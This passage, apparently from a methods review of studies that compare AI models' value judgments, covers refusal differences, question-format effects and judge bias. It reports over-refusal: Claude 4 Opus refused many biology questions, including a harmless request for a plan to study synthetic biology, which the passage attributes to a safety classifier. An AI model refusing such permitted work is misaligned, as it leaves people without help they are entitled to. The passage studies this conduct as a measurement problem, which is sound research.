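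Refusals can create differences between models that are unrelated to how each model weighs a case. Claude 4 Opus refused far more questions about biology than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a classifier that Anthropic deployed with Opus to block biological risks. In the reanalysis of their data, Tim rewrote borderline requests to express values that a model ranked highly, and the models generally refused them as often as before. This also suggests that refusal may depend more on a fixed rule than on a balance of values, though the test began from only ten handwritten questions. Running a model with and without its filter would show how much the filter contributes, but usually only the developer can do that.

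How a study measures judgments can also make similar models look different. In Hung's study of preferences, most of the differences between models depended on how the question was asked. In *JudgeProfile*, the Mistral model ran with an additional default system prompt, which may account for part of its distance from the other judges. Models used as scorers may also favour their own family. Claude 4 Opus wrote the scales for judging Claude's own answers in the study of value conflicts, and all three judges in Philosophy Bench came from developers whose models were being tested. Having people score a random sample of the answers, without knowing which model wrote them, would test for this bias. A crossed design, with every model tested in each of several question formats, would show whether differences between models in an attribute's effect stay in the same direction.
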